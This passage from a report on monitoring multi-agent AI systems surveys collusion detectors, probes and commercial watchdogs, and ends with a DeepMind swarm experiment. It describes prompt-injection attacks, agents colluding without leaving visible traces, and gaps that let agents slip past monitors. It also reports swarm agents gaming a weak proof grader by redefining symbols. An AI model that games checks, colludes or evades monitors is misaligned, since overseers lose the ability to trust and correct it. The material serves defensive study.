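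The detector XG-Guard trains only on discussions without attacks. It learns to match agents with the theme of their own discussion rather than that of another. Pan and colleagues tested it with attacks through agents' instructions, tools and memories, in teams linked as chains, trees, stars and random networks. Its AUROC ranged from 0.87 to nearly 1.00 over 24 settings, compared with 0.56 to 0.94 for BlindGuard, the best earlier detector that needs no labelled attacks. G-Safeguard, which learns from labelled attacks, usually scored slightly higher than XG-Guard.

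Accurate detection didn't always restore good behaviour. In star-shaped teams, XG-Guard cut the share of agents misbehaving after three rounds from 39% to 5% when the attack used tools, but only from 47% to 21% when the attack used corrupted instructions on common-sense questions. In the second case, G-Safeguard ranked the agents perfectly, yet 18% still misbehaved. Much of the remaining misbehaviour is probably ordinary wrong answers, which the measure also counts as misbehaviour.

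The token scores also help whoever investigates an alarm. XG-Guard highlighted phrases such as "find the personal details", though it sometimes highlighted punctuation too. A bigger practical problem is that Pan and colleagues set it to isolate the three highest-scoring agents, however low their scores are. This setting would leave a purchasing team of four with one agent, even when nothing was wrong.

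### LumiMAS: reading the whole run as one sequence

A watchdog can also monitor a whole team of agents without a graph. *LumiMAS* (Solomon, Yerushalmi Levi and colleagues, 2025) logs all the agents' activity in a common format and treats it as a single sequence. The log includes the start and finish of the application and each agent, every model and tool call, running times, token counts and the models' text output.

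LumiMAS has three detectors. Each is an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, so a large reconstruction error indicates an unusual input. The behavioural detector uses measurements of each agent's turn, such as its duration and the number of tools used. The semantic detector uses embeddings of the text. The combined detector uses the compressed versions from both, which should help it detect mismatches between an agent's words and its behaviour, such as when an agent says it is doing a quick check but takes ten minutes.

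Solomon and colleagues tested LumiMAS on seven applications, including a trip planner and a property team. They built two of the seven to provoke hallucinations and bias. The table covers the five applications on the CrewAI platform, with agents running on GPT-4o mini. Each cell shows the detection rate followed by the false-positive rate.

| Failure | Behavioural | Semantic | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
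| Hallucination | 64% / 13% | 63% / 20% | 65% / 12% |
| Bias | 63% / 46% | 67% / 44% | 65% / 33% |
| Malicious user input | 83% / 40% | 87% / 23% | 84% / 24% |
| Malicious web page | 97% / 9% | 91% / 9% | 94% / 6% |
| Poisoned database | 80% / 75% | 71% / 28% | 61% / 65% |

The detectors did best with the malicious web page, which changed how long agents ran by sending them from one deceptive link to the next. They did worst with the poisoned database, which changed only the content. In that case, the combined detector flagged a larger share of harmless runs than of poisoned ones, so adding behavioural data to the text made detection worse. A GPT-4o judge that read each agent's input and output flagged 89% of the poisoned runs and 30% of the harmless ones.

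Overall, the combined detector caught 77% of failures and flagged 27% of harmless runs. At that rate, the firm would get about 260 false alarms a year from 980 harmless purchases. LumiMAS can pass flagged runs to a language model that classifies the failure. This step cut the false-positive rate by about 60% on average, but the model often misclassified deliberate attacks as hallucinations. The detectors' main advantage is speed. The combined one took 0.06 seconds per decision, while the fastest approach based on a language model took over 8 seconds.

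These detectors need a lot of preparation. Solomon and colleagues collected over 2,000 harmless runs for each application and used examples of the failures to set the alarm threshold. A firm facing a new kind of failure wouldn't have such examples. It would also have to retrain the detectors after replacing a tool.

### Measuring collusion by its cost

Errors can spread without any agent intending it, but collusion involves agents coordinating towards a goal their principals didn't set. Such goals are hard to observe, so *Colosseum* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) instead measures how much the coordination worsens the result, using tasks for which the best possible result can be calculated.

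Let F(x) be the value of the agents' joint choices x for the whole system, and let x* be the best joint choice. The overall regret is F(x*) − F(x). A coalition is Δ-collusive if its choices lower the system's value by at least Δ. If nobody can calculate the best value, the value the same system normally achieves replaces it. An agent's individual regret is the most it could have gained by changing only its own choice. The coalition advantage is the average individual regret of the outsiders minus that of the members.

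Here is a small invented case. Three ordering agents, A, B and C, each have to buy the same machine from one of two suppliers, North and South, and each gets credit for its own savings. The discount depends on how many of them choose the same supplier:

| Buyers at the supplier | Saving each at North | Saving each at South |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 euros | 0 euros |
| 2 | 100 euros | 400 euros |
| 3 | 300 euros | 250 euros |

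The firm does best if all three go to North, which saves 900 euros. But A and B privately agree on South and tell C that everyone is going to North. They save 400 euros each and C saves nothing, so the total is 800 euros and the overall regret is 100 euros.

If A alone had switched to North, it would have saved only 100 euros, so its regret is zero, and so is B's. C could have saved 250 euros by joining them at South, so its regret is 250. The coalition advantage is 250 − 0 = 250 euros. The firm lost fairly little, but the gap in regret shows that A and B benefited.

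This gap can reveal collusion that overall regret does not show. In a simulated hospital system, Nakamura and colleagues told some coalitions to benefit themselves without lowering the total. When a coalition included the agent in charge of shared resources, its members usually benefited while overall regret stayed close to normal. Coalitions of ordinary departments were less successful, so it makes sense to watch powerful agents more closely.

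The numbers would be the same if A and B had misunderstood the discount, because regret measures the effect of a choice, not the intention behind it. The method also requires the auditor to know which agents form the coalition, so it is better suited to testing a system before use than to finding unknown colluders in a live one.

### When words and actions disagree

In the main experiment, Nakamura and colleagues gave two agents in a cooperative team a secret channel, without telling them to collude. They tested 19 models and compared the results with those of a team that had only a public channel. They measured actions by coalition advantage and had GPT-5.4 rate the messages for collusion from 0 to 5.

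| | Coalition advantage rose | Message rating rose by at least 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Secret channel only | 11 of 19 models | 2 of 19 |
| Secret channel and instruction to favour the pair | 15 of 19 | 15 of 19 |

Models whose messages looked more collusive didn't tend to gain a larger advantage. The correlation was weak and slightly negative in both groups (−0.24 and −0.14). Some agents gained an advantage without sending any suspicious messages, which Nakamura and colleagues call "hidden collusion". Others planned to collude but then often chose harmless actions, which they call "collusion on paper". A watchdog that reads only messages would miss the hidden collusion and raise alarms about agents that colluded only on paper.

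The result for agents without an instruction is less alarming than it sounds, because 11 of 19 models is close to the half or so that would show a rise by chance if the secret channel had no effect. The channel also gave the pair more room to coordinate, and Nakamura and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully separate this from the effect of secrecy. In one of their examples, an agent uses the channel to claim a task that suits it and suggest another for its partner so that they don't duplicate work, which most people would call teamwork.

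### GroupGuard: who supports whom

Colluding agents may also reveal themselves by how they treat other agents. *GroupGuard* (Tao, Zheng et al., 2026) describes three tactics. In false consensus, the attackers keep endorsing each other and question any agent that disagrees. In targeted suppression, they all discredit one agent. In group exclusion, they reject everything that agents outside their group propose. Attackers using these tactics misled teams on 43% to 54% of questions on average, depending on the tactic and the model, compared with 27% to 47% for attackers that didn't coordinate.

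GroupGuard has an auditor agent that labels each message as support, a challenge or plain information, and draws a graph of these relations. It finds tightly knit groups and scores them. For false consensus, the score is

S = α × loyalty + (1 − α) × aggression

where loyalty measures how much the members support each other and aggression how strongly they attack dissenters. For group exclusion, the share of outsiders that the group attacks replaces aggression. An agent counts as a victim of suppression only if it receives unusually many challenges, its share of supportive messages drops sharply, and most of the challenges come from a few sources.

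But honest agents can produce the same graph. If the planner and the payments agent both have the correct approval limit, they will support each other and challenge an ordering agent that gets it wrong. GroupGuard therefore tests suspected agents with a trap called a honeypot. It asks them multiple-choice questions whose options range from harmless to malicious, using the questions that best separated honest from malicious agents in a simulation. If an agent fails, GroupGuard permanently cuts its outgoing edges, so other agents no longer receive its messages.

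Tao and colleagues report a detection accuracy of 88% at best. By default, their teams had five agents, two of them attackers, and at most three rounds of discussion. Accuracy differs from a detection rate because it also counts harmless agents that were correctly left unflagged, so a detector that never flagged anyone would still be 60% accurate on these teams.

### Looking inside the models

Careful colluders can hide their signals in ordinary conversation, which makes collusion hard to detect with a judge or a graph of the messages. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026) instead examine the models' activations, the numbers a model computes internally while it processes text. They count a group as colluding if its members have communicated and all take an action the system's operator considers harmful, whatever the members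 intend.

Their benchmark, NARCBench, starts with 50 scenarios in which a committee of four agents votes on a decision. In half the runs, some agents have a private channel and instructions to push through a bad option. The researchers train a probe on these runs, a simple classifier that finds the direction d in the activations that best separates colluders from honest agents. A new agent with activations z gets the score s = z · d, and a higher score means it looks more like a colluder.

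The watchdog then combines the scores of the whole group. One method takes the highest score. Another subtracts the average of the two lowest scores from the average of the two highest. With invented scores of 2.1, 1.9, 0.2 and 0.0, the first method gives 2.1 and the second gives 2.0 − 0.1 = 1.9. A third directly measures how similar the agents' activations are, and two more train a further classifier. None of the five performed best in all the tests, and no method is known to be best in general, because the best choice depends on how many agents collude and how strong the signal is.

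The probes then faced tasks that they hadn't trained on:

| Test | Result with the best method |
|---|---|
| Committees in unfamiliar subject areas | AUROC 1.00 |
| Blackjack, with signals hidden in table talk | AUROC 0.99–1.00 |
| Six other kinds of task, such as sabotaging a code review | 38% detected at 1% false positives (Llama 3.1 70B) |
| Agents that nobody had told to collude | AUROC 0.73 |

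The blackjack result is impressive, since a Claude Sonnet judge that had seen examples of collusion from the committee tests caught only 11 of 20 colluding runs. But the last row is closer to what a firm would worry about. Pairs of agents had to review each other's work, but a software fault kept them from sending enough of it to check, and some approved it anyway. Three of the five methods did no better than chance. The agents put the collusion into words in only 2 of 229 such rounds, though Rose and colleagues note that some agents may just have shown poor judgement.

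Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, found a likely reason why the probes transfer poorly. In the committee runs, every colluder had received an instruction to collude and no honest agent had, so a probe could succeed by detecting the instruction. When the researchers added agents that received the same instruction but refused, the NARCBench probe did not distinguish them from the colluders (AUROC 0.46). A probe trained with refusers among its honest examples separated the two groups perfectly, but its AUROC fell to 0.61 once the researchers removed the instruction and the private messages from the text the model processed.

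They also point out that NARCBench scores its committees after the vote. A rule that only checks for votes for the bad option then reaches an AUROC of 0.99. The rule is useless before the vote, when an alarm could still prevent the bad choice.

Some of the signal does come from the agents' decisions. Mohsin and Rahman gave agents the same instruction but let each decide whether to follow it, and trained a probe on these choices. The best version of the probe caught 45% of collusion attempts before the vote, at a false-positive rate of 1%. In 57% of the attempts, no colluder had yet argued for the bad option in public, and the best detector that Mohsin and Rahman could build from the agents' public positions caught only 5%.

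A probe that recognises instructions can still be useful when the firm can't see an instruction itself, for instance when one hidden in a supplier's web page has entered the ordering agent's text. The probe would also flag an agent that read the instruction and ignored it, so an alarm should lead to an investigation, not an immediate shutdown. Mohsin and Rahman add that the threshold needs resetting for each new kind of task. Probes also need access to the inside of every model, so a firm that rents closed models over the internet can't use them.

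### Full logs, known agents and an honest majority

Methods that rely on messages need complete logs. If the two ordering agents also talk through a channel that nobody records, the edge between them is missing from the graph. Probes can work without the text of such conversations, but the watchdog still needs every agent's activations.

The watchdog also has to know which agents belong to the system. If the ordering agent starts a helper under another account, the helper's purchases form a separate graph, and the diamond disappears. Mohsin and Rahman note that the divided-up attacks Makins and colleagues studied got through unless the defender knew which agents belonged to the system.

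The assumption that most agents are behaving well is the one most likely to fail unnoticed. XG-Guard's theme is an average, so it moves with the majority. Suppose eight agents are on a line, with honest ones at 0 and bad ones at 1. If three are bad, the average is 0.375, and the bad agents are further from it (0.625 away) than the honest ones (0.375 away). If five are bad, the average is 0.625, and the honest agents become the outliers. GUARDIAN has a similar weakness because it learns what is normal from the discussion it is checking.

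This can happen without an attacker. In a team where cheating has spread, as in Vaid's experiments, the agent that stops and reports the faulty test is the outlier, so a watchdog that removes outliers would remove it.

Comparing the agents' probe scores with each other doesn't solve this either. If all four members of a committee collude and score about 2, the difference between the top two and the bottom two is close to zero. The highest score would still raise an alarm, because the threshold comes from honest runs elsewhere and not from the group. A spending limit doesn't depend on the group either, because the split order totals 6,000 euros no matter how many agents approve it.

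## Watchdog agents that read and judge

Ordinary code can add up two invoices and compare the total with a spending limit, but it can't determine whether a manager's email that reads "fine, go ahead" approves the laser cutter, the workstations or a team lunch. That requires reading the email in context, which a language model can do within seconds at any time of day. Several research systems therefore use language models as watchdogs, as do the monitoring products that Google, Apollo Research and Microsoft announced in 2026.

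Anyone who sets up such a watchdog has to choose what the model reads, which policy it applies, what kind of verdict it returns, and whether it can stop the other agents or only report them.

### Setting up the watchdog

A watchdog that reads more generally judges better, but it is slower and more expensive to run. *Announcing Watcher Live*, Apollo Research's launch post for a commercial watchdog that monitors coding agents, reports that showing the monitor more of the trace almost always helped in tests. Leaving out tool results, which make up most of a trace, reduced accuracy only slightly, so the post recommends this as a compromise. In the purchasing firm, a watchdog without tool results would see that the supplier researcher had opened a supplier's website, but it wouldn't see an instruction hidden there. It would have to detect the problem from the agent's odd behaviour afterwards.

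The policy can be long. Apollo Research tried many shortened versions of its monitoring instructions, and all of them did worse. The watchdog also gets a fresh copy of the policy for every check, so a rule can't be lost in a summary, as happened with the agent that deleted emails without approval.

Some watchdogs return "allow" or "deny", while others return a score. Most add a short explanation for whoever handles the alarm.

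A watchdog that can block an action has to judge it before it happens, so the agents wait while the watchdog reads. A watchdog that only flags problems can read a copy of the trace afterwards, using a slower and more capable model, but by then a payment may already have gone through. The firm would probably want to block suspicious payments and only flag suspicious supplier comparisons, because it can still reject a bad recommendation the next morning.

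### An early comparison of three designs

In 2024, researchers were still asking where in a system to put the judging model. Domkundwar, NS and colleagues (2024), in *Safeguarding AI Agents*, built a small customer-support system that could search the web, and added a safeguard in three different ways:

- **Filter:** a GPT-4o model outside the system checks the user's request and the final answer, and blocks either one if it is unsafe.
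- **Safety agent:** an extra agent inside the system reviews the answer and edits out the unsafe parts.
- **Delegation with embedded checks:** a manager agent hands out the work and consults a safety agent before every handoff.

They tested the designs with 21 malicious prompts on subjects such as weapons and self-harm, and scored each response from 0 (highly dangerous) to 3 (completely safe). These are the averages for the text prompts:

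| Model | No safeguard | Filter | Safety agent | Delegation with checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 1.87 | 2.94 | 2.81 | 3.00 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 1.31 | 2.75 | 2.63 | 2.81 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 | 2.88 | 2.69 | 2.88 |
| Gemma 2 | 1.81 | 2.94 | 2.75 | 2.94 |

All three safeguards clearly helped, but the test is too small to rank them. The averages are consistent with 16 text prompts and 5 image prompts, in which case the gap between 2.94 and 3.00 comes from a single response that scored 2 instead of 3. Delegation with checks took two to three minutes longer per answer than the safety agent did.

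A bigger problem is that the test contained no harmless requests, so a system that refused everything would have scored a perfect 3. The filter refused most of the prompts outright. The delegating system sometimes offered the user a safe alternative, which is more useful but earned no extra points.

The study also evaluated only what the system told its user, but the purchasing firm is more worried about orders and payments. Later tests of watchdogs usually examine what agents do and include harmless tasks to measure false alarms.

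### SentinelAgent: messages, agents and routes

*SentinelAgent*, from researchers at Visa and George Mason University, describes a watchdog that follows the graph of a running system. Before the system starts, a language model reads the description of every agent and tool, then lists the routes that work normally takes and the routes an attack might take. Security experts then correct the list. The researchers decided against treating every unlisted route as an attack because it would cause too many false alarms.

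During a run, the watchdog does the following:

1. It collects events from the trace and adds them to the graph.
2. It checks each node with Granite Guardian, a safety model from IBM that looks for attempts to override an agent's rules and for tool calls that the agent has made up.
3. It checks each edge for planted instructions, using a tool called LlamaFirewall.
4. It compares the route so far with the list of attack routes. If they match, it repeats the checks on nodes and edges with a lower threshold for raising an alarm.
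5. If the stricter checks also find nothing, it passes the case to a person.

Lowering the threshold for flagging messages on a risky route makes sense. In the purchasing firm, a slightly odd message about bank details deserves more suspicion if it is going to the payments agent next.

The researchers tried the design on two systems. The first was an email assistant whose three agents classify incoming mail, summarise it and write replies. In one attack, a malicious email made the assistant send a reply containing false information in the user's name. In another, an email was designed to extract details of the user's calendar and tasks. SentinelAgent detected both, partly because the assistant used a recipient address it had no permission to write to and requested information outside its role.

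Another warning sign was that the email went straight from the classifier to the agent that writes replies. But the assistant uses the same route for ordinary automatic replies, so this sign alone would cause many false alarms.

The second system was Magentic-One, a general-purpose team of agents from Microsoft. The attackers' request looked like a document-summary task, but it contained code that sent data out. The orchestrator passed it on without checking it, and another agent ran the code. SentinelAgent traced the attack from the original request to the harmful action and isolated that part of the run.

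A handful of staged attacks can show that a method works in principle, but not how often it works. The firm therefore can't use the case studies to estimate what share of attacks the watchdog would detect or how often it would interrupt legitimate work.

### QuadSentinel: a policy turned into logic

A model that reads a policy afresh for each case may interpret it differently each time. Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *QuadSentinel*, reduce this problem by translating the policy into logic before the agents start work. GPT-4o breaks the text into simple facts that can be true or false, called predicates, and rules that combine them. An expert can then correct the result. For example, "do not publish sensitive information" becomes

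¬(sensitive_info ∧ publish_content)

where ¬ means "not" and ∧ means "and". The purchasing rule would be ¬(places_order ∧ above_5000 ∧ ¬approved).

Once the agents are running, a team of four guards checks every message and every action before it goes through:

- **State tracker:** keeps a list of which facts are currently true. For each new event, a language model re-evaluates only the most relevant facts, plus any that the rules for that type of action require. The others stay as they were.
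- **Threat watcher:** keeps a risk score between 0 and 1 for each agent.
- **Policy verifier:** applies the rules to the current facts. If a rule fails, it also identifies the smallest set of facts that caused the failure.
- **Referee:** weighs the broken rules and the agent's risk score, and decides whether to allow the event. A small model makes the first ruling, and a stronger one reviews denials and unclear cases.

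If the referee blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and can try again. For example, the ordering agent might learn that its order is above 5,000 euros and lacks approval, then ask the manager to approve it.

The threat watcher updates its score τ after each event:

new τ = α × old τ + (1 − α) × risk of the event

With an illustrative α of 0.8, a message with a risk of 1 raises an agent's score from 0 to 0.20. A second such message raises it to 0.36, and a harmless one then lowers it to 0.29. A high score makes the guards check more facts and treat violations more strictly, so an agent that has behaved suspiciously stays under closer watch for a while.

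Yang and colleagues compared QuadSentinel with ShieldAgent, a guard for single agents that checks only tool calls. On ST-WebAgentBench, a set of office tasks on websites, QuadSentinel's detection rate was 10.1 percentage points higher and its false-positive rate 1.0 point lower. It also did better on AgentHarm, which pairs harmful tasks with similar harmless ones. On AgentHarm, the researchers then removed parts of the design to find out what each contributed:

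| Version | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full system | 85.2% | 2.3% | 97.4% |
| No second opinion for the referee | 100% | 34.1% | 74.6% |
| No threat watcher | 81.8% | 9.1% | 90.0% |
| All facts re-evaluated every time | 85.2% | 7.4% | 92.0% |

Re-evaluating every fact made the guard worse, probably because irrelevant facts distracted it. The second opinion from a stronger model made the most difference. The percentages fit 176 harmful and 176 harmless tasks, so the stronger model cleared 56 of the 60 harmless tasks the small model would have blocked, but also let through 26 harmful ones. If these rates held in the purchasing firm, the full system would catch about 17 of the 20 violations a year and raise about 22 false alarms. Without the second opinion, it would catch all 20 but raise about 334 false alarms. Few managers would accept that many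 for office chair purchases, though some might for payments to new bank accounts.

AgentHarm tests whether a system complies with a harmful request, so these results are limited evidence about dangers that arise between agents. The split workstation order would also be hard for QuadSentinel to handle, because a predicate is only true or false and can't keep a running total. Somebody would have to define a predicate such as "related orders exceed 5,000 euros", and the state tracker's language model would have to calculate the sum correctly.

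The verifier can also reason validly and still reach the wrong conclusion if the facts it receives are false. If the supplier researcher falsely claims that the manager has approved the laser cutter and the state tracker accepts the claim, the verifier will conclude that the order is allowed. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker might fool the state tracker in this way, and that the guards can't detect a danger that the policy doesn't mention.

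These watchdogs add substantial overhead. On AgentHarm, QuadSentinel used nearly as many tokens as the agents it was guarding and lengthened the runs by a third. ShieldAgent lengthened them by 62%, and GuardAgent, which writes new code for its checks, more than doubled their length.

### A cheap pass first, then a closer look

Some commercial watchdogs reduce costs by working in two stages. A fast, cheap check covers everything, and a more capable model reads only what the check flags as suspicious.

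Suppose the cheap check passes on 95% of the violations and 6% of the harmless purchases. The capable model then flags 90% of the violations it receives and 5% of the harmless purchases. Multiplying the two stages gives the overall rates:

- **Detection rate:** 0.95 × 0.90 = 85.5%
- **False-positive rate:** 0.06 × 0.05 = 0.3%

With these invented figures, the capable model would read about 78 of the firm's 1,000 purchases, and the firm would catch about 17 of the 20 violations with 3 false alarms.

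The second-stage model reviews only what the first check flags, so a more capable model there wouldn't catch what the first check misses. If the first check looks for unusual behaviour, an ordering agent that has been splitting purchases for months will pass every time, because splitting them no longer looks unusual.

### Google's Agent Anomaly Detection

According to Google Cloud's *Agent Anomaly Detection overview*, Google's product first uses statistical methods and small machine-learning models to pick out unusual sessions. A language model then reads those sessions, decides whether there is a threat and explains why. If necessary, a further stage examines individual tool calls and their parameters.

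Help Net Security's *Google’s new agent security system detects tool misuse, loops and rogue behavior* describes a user who asks an inventory agent to show 100 items at a time. The agent keeps calling its `list_inventory` tool from different starting points until it has fetched the whole catalogue. Nothing fails, and the agent breaks no explicit rule. The statistical stage flags the session because of the number of calls and their repetition. The language model then classifies the exchange as systematic copying of the catalogue. It reports "resource exhaustion" with critical severity and a probability of 95%, and recommends measures such as limiting how often this user can call the tool.

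The verdict may well be right, but an employee doing the annual stocktake could produce much the same session. The 95% is the system's own confidence. Google's overview gives no detection rate or false-positive rate, so a customer can't tell whether 95 in 100 such findings are correct.

The analysis runs on logs, separately from the agents' work, so it causes no delay but also can't stop the action it evaluates. In the example, the user might already have the whole catalogue. A developer can have the application fetch the findings and block later tool calls if the severity and probability are high enough. The purchasing firm could still lose one payment before the application blocks the next.

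As of late 2026, the product was in private preview and covered only agents built with Google's development kit and running on its platform. It also requires logs to include the full text of prompts and responses, which some firms may not want to store. The built-in detectors look for general problems such as misuse of tools, abuse of permissions, endless loops and agents that abandon their role. Google is working on a feature that would let customers describe their own anomalies in plain language, combine them with fixed rules, and test them on past traffic. The firm's 5,000-euro limit would fit naturally there.

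### Apollo Research's Watcher

Apollo Research introduced Watcher in February 2026, arguing in *Apollo x Tailscale* (2026) that human attention becomes the bottleneck once an organisation runs hundreds of agents. Watcher is mainly for coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex, though developers can connect other kinds. Unlike Google's product, Watcher can block an action before it happens.

Each action goes through up to three stages. Simple text rules approve or deny the obvious cases, such as reading a file. An inexpensive model then scores the rest and is meant to send anything doubtful to a more capable model, which makes the final decision. Of every 1,000 actions in the company's own work, the rules settle about 550, the inexpensive model sends on about 60, and Watcher blocks fewer than one.

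Both models score the severity of an action from 1 to 10, and the customer chooses the threshold, which is 6 by default for both.

| Severity | When Watcher should block | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Never | Installing a well-known package that the task needs |
| 4–6 | Under strict settings | Opening a file of passwords without needing to |
| 7–8 | Under permissive settings too | Giving itself lasting administrator rights |
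| 9–10 | Always | Sending money without clear authorisation |

The score reflects both the action and what is likely to happen next. If an agent has just read a planted instruction and then tries to open a file of passwords, nothing has leaked yet, but the next step will probably leak the passwords. Watcher should therefore score the action higher than it would in an ordinary session.

Apollo Research prefers this kind of judgement to fixed rules because the same command can be harmless or dangerous. Installing a package may be necessary for the task, or it may download malicious code. Yang and colleagues instead insist on explicit rules, so that an auditor can see why the guard blocked something. Their approach still involves judgement, because a language model has to decide whether a condition such as "sensitive information" applies. For the purchasing firm, a rule suits the approval limit,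 but deciding whether a new supplier looks genuine calls for judgement.

Of the three companies, only Apollo Research appears to publish detection rates. Its test set, made by inserting failures of a chosen severity into real programming sessions, contains 1,965 tool calls from 900 sessions.

| | Default | Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Detection rate, severity 8–10 | 92.9% | 88.4% |
| False-positive rate, severity 1–3 | 0% | Under 1% |
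| Added cost | 3–5% | 1–3% |
| Added delay | 6–8% | 8–12% |

These are good results, and the company deserves credit for publishing them along with the scoring scale. But the table leaves out severities 4 to 7, which include the threshold and presumably most of the hard decisions. The default version caught every case at severities 9 and 10, so all its misses were at severity 8, which covers actions like starting an unsupervised helper agent with broad permissions. If the three levels were equally common in the test, it missed about a fifth of the severity 8 cases.

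The figures may also be somewhat optimistic, since the company chose the models, thresholds and context based on results from its own evaluations. A researcher labelled just over 100 steps by hand, and the company used these to check an automated process that labelled the rest.

Watcher also has trailing monitors for problems that can't be seen in a single action, according to Apollo Research's *Watcher*, a technical guide for customers. They periodically reread a stretch of the session and look for patterns, such as an agent that drifts off its task or claims to have finished without checking its work. If a monitor's score is high enough, Watcher can insert a suggestion into the agent's context. Agents generally follow these suggestions, though less reliably when they are already committed to the wrong approach.

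A trailing monitor that reads one session at a time would still miss the split workstation order if each ordering agent worked in its own session. Customers can also view all sessions across the organisation, but somebody would have to think to compare the two orders.

The guide also recommends mixing models from different companies, because a watchdog built on the same model as the agent may miss the same problems. In the company's experience, GPT models tend to be too suspicious, and Claude models can be too trusting of their own reasoning.

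### Microsoft's Guardian Agents

Microsoft announced its Guardian Agents in October 2026 as part of a security system called Project Perception. They mainly add to how the system responds to an alarm. Help Net Security's *Microsoft wants to limit AI agents’ permissions when they stray* (2026) describes a risk assessment for each agent that Microsoft updates continuously as the agent works. The assessment is based on what the agent can reach, how much damage it could do, and signs that it is departing from what the user wanted.

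As the risk rises, the system can limit the agent to read-only access, cut off some of its network connections, or require a human's approval. It isolates or stops the agent only at the highest risk levels. For example, an agent that processes expenses, comes across suspicious instructions, and then attempts something unrelated could lose the power to approve expenses but continue to review them. Each agent has its own identity, so the employee it works for keeps full access.

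This makes false alarms much less disruptive. If the purchasing firm's watchdog wrongly suspects the payments agent, the agent could keep matching invoices to orders while a person checks the case, and only the payments would wait. The firm could then set a lower threshold and catch more violations.

Microsoft is also trying to find agents that nobody has registered. Its security tools can now recognise 60 types of agent running on company computers, including Claude Code and Codex.

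Microsoft argues that safeguards should sit outside the agent. In a blog post quoted in TechRadar's *Microsoft admits 'frontier models can't be trusted', unveils new security tools*, Nadim Abdo, a vice president at the company, writes, "We should not ask a model to be its own security authority." Hayete Gallot, who leads Microsoft's security business, says in The Indian Express' *Microsoft expands Project Perception to monitor, contain rogue AI agents inside enterprises* that frontier models can't be trusted wherever they come from, and that agents will collude to reach their goals even if nobody has attacked them.

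If so, the same doubt applies to the Guardian Agents, which also rely on AI models. To address this, Microsoft surrounds them with fixed controls, lets security teams set the policies, and leaves consequential decisions to people. These measures limit the harm from a guardian's mistaken actions, but not from problems it overlooks. Microsoft doesn't appear to have published a detection rate for them, so a customer would have to measure one, for instance by staging a few unapproved purchases and counting how many the guardians catch.

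## When agents report on one another

The purchasing firm's four working agents see some of each other's work, so they could also raise an alarm. When the payments agent receives two invoices, each for three workstations and both traceable to the same shopping list, it could tell the manager before paying. *Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes peers like this one, which report violations alongside their own work, from shadow agents, which observe without taking part. Apollo Research's Watcher is a shadow agent in this sense because it places no orders and pays no invoices.

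The argument for relying on peer agents is that they see the work closely and cost nothing extra, since they are already running. But the firm benefits only if a peer notices the misconduct, chooses to report it, and reaches someone who acts on the report. The most detailed evidence on whether this happens comes from an experiment designed to study something else.

### The DeepMind research swarm

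In September 2026, Google DeepMind published *A Case Study on Emergent Cheating and Whistleblowing in Autonomous Research Swarms*. According to The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway*, the researchers wanted to see how a large group of agents collaborates. They gave 100 agents, all running on Gemini 3.1 Pro, 71 mathematical conjectures to prove in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs. The agents had a public board, private messages and a shared library, to which the system added every proof the grader accepted. They could also send complaints to a feedback address. Their instructions forbade cheating and warned that the grader would detect and reject any attempt.

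The grader was weaker than the warning suggested. Kumari (2026) explains in *Can AI agents police each other?* that it looked for forbidden keywords, matched parts of the code and ran the file through Lean, but didn't fully check that a proof established the intended statement. After 57 minutes, when the swarm had properly solved 37 problems, an agent called prover-theta got stuck on a problem and found the gap. The keyword filter blocked only four commands and allowed the one for redefining symbols, so an agent could leave the text of a conjecture intact, change what its symbols meant and prove something trivial, as if "proving" that 2 + 2 = 5 by first defining 5 to mean 4.

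Agents that opened accepted proofs in the library to learn good technique worked out the trick and copied it, and some later passed it on in messages. Within 27 minutes of the discovery, the swarm had "solved" the remaining 34 problems.

| Group | Share | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Exploiters | 9% | Ignored the rule and used the trick |
| Converts | 5% | Held back at first, then used it |
| Whistleblowers | 24% | Refused to cheat and protested |
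| Unaware | 62% | Kept working on real proofs until the problems ran out |

In *Import AI 472*, a newsletter on AI research, Clark summarises the paper's explanation of why some agents changed their minds. Each problem went to whoever submitted a proof first, so honest agents kept losing problems they were still working on. The agents that changed their minds also saw fake proofs pass the grader, and one concluded that the warning "now appears to be a bluff".

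The whistleblowers protested in several ways. Prover-beta audited the library, told three peers that the new proofs contained no mathematics, demanded disqualifications and stopped working until the organisers restored order. Prover-rho confirmed the flaw in its own test file but didn't exploit it. It posted a public warning, filed a bug report and quit. Prover-phi asked the organisers to take away the cheaters' credit and reopen the problems. Even some of the agents that cheated sent in technical descriptions of the flaw and ways to fix it.

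None of this stopped the cheating. Nobody monitored the feedback address during the run, and the researchers read the complaints only afterwards. The agents could not dispute a proof, remove it from the library or penalise the agent that submitted it.

The 24% includes agents that boycotted the work or warned their peers, so the share that tried to reach a human may be smaller. Prover-phi suspected the run was an alignment test, and an agent that suspects a test may behave better than usual. The Next Web reports that the behaviour recurred in independent runs, but the percentages come from only one run.

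### How much peers notice and what it costs

The swarm is poor evidence that peers notice misconduct. The 62 unaware agents had access to the shared library but were busy with their own proofs. A watchdog with no other job could have read each proof as it entered the library.

The peers that did notice judged the situation fairly well. Of the 38 agents that encountered the trick, 24 refused to use it and protested. Prover-rho could also test its suspicion because it was working on the same kind of problem with the same tools. Peers therefore seem better suited to adding detail and a second opinion than to replacing a watchdog that covers everything.

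Reporting also takes time. Prover-beta and prover-rho gave up their own work to protest. Ordinary coordination already takes a lot of time. In *Avalon-M1*, Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026) trained agents to work as small organisations. On six long tasks, coordination took 28% of working time when the lead agent could hire up to four specialists, and 34% when it could hire eight. If the payments agent has to read both invoices anyway, a report takes one more message. If the firm also asks it to audit the planner and the supplier researcher, the agent has to do a watchdog's work as well as process invoices.

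### No known warning from 1,200 agents

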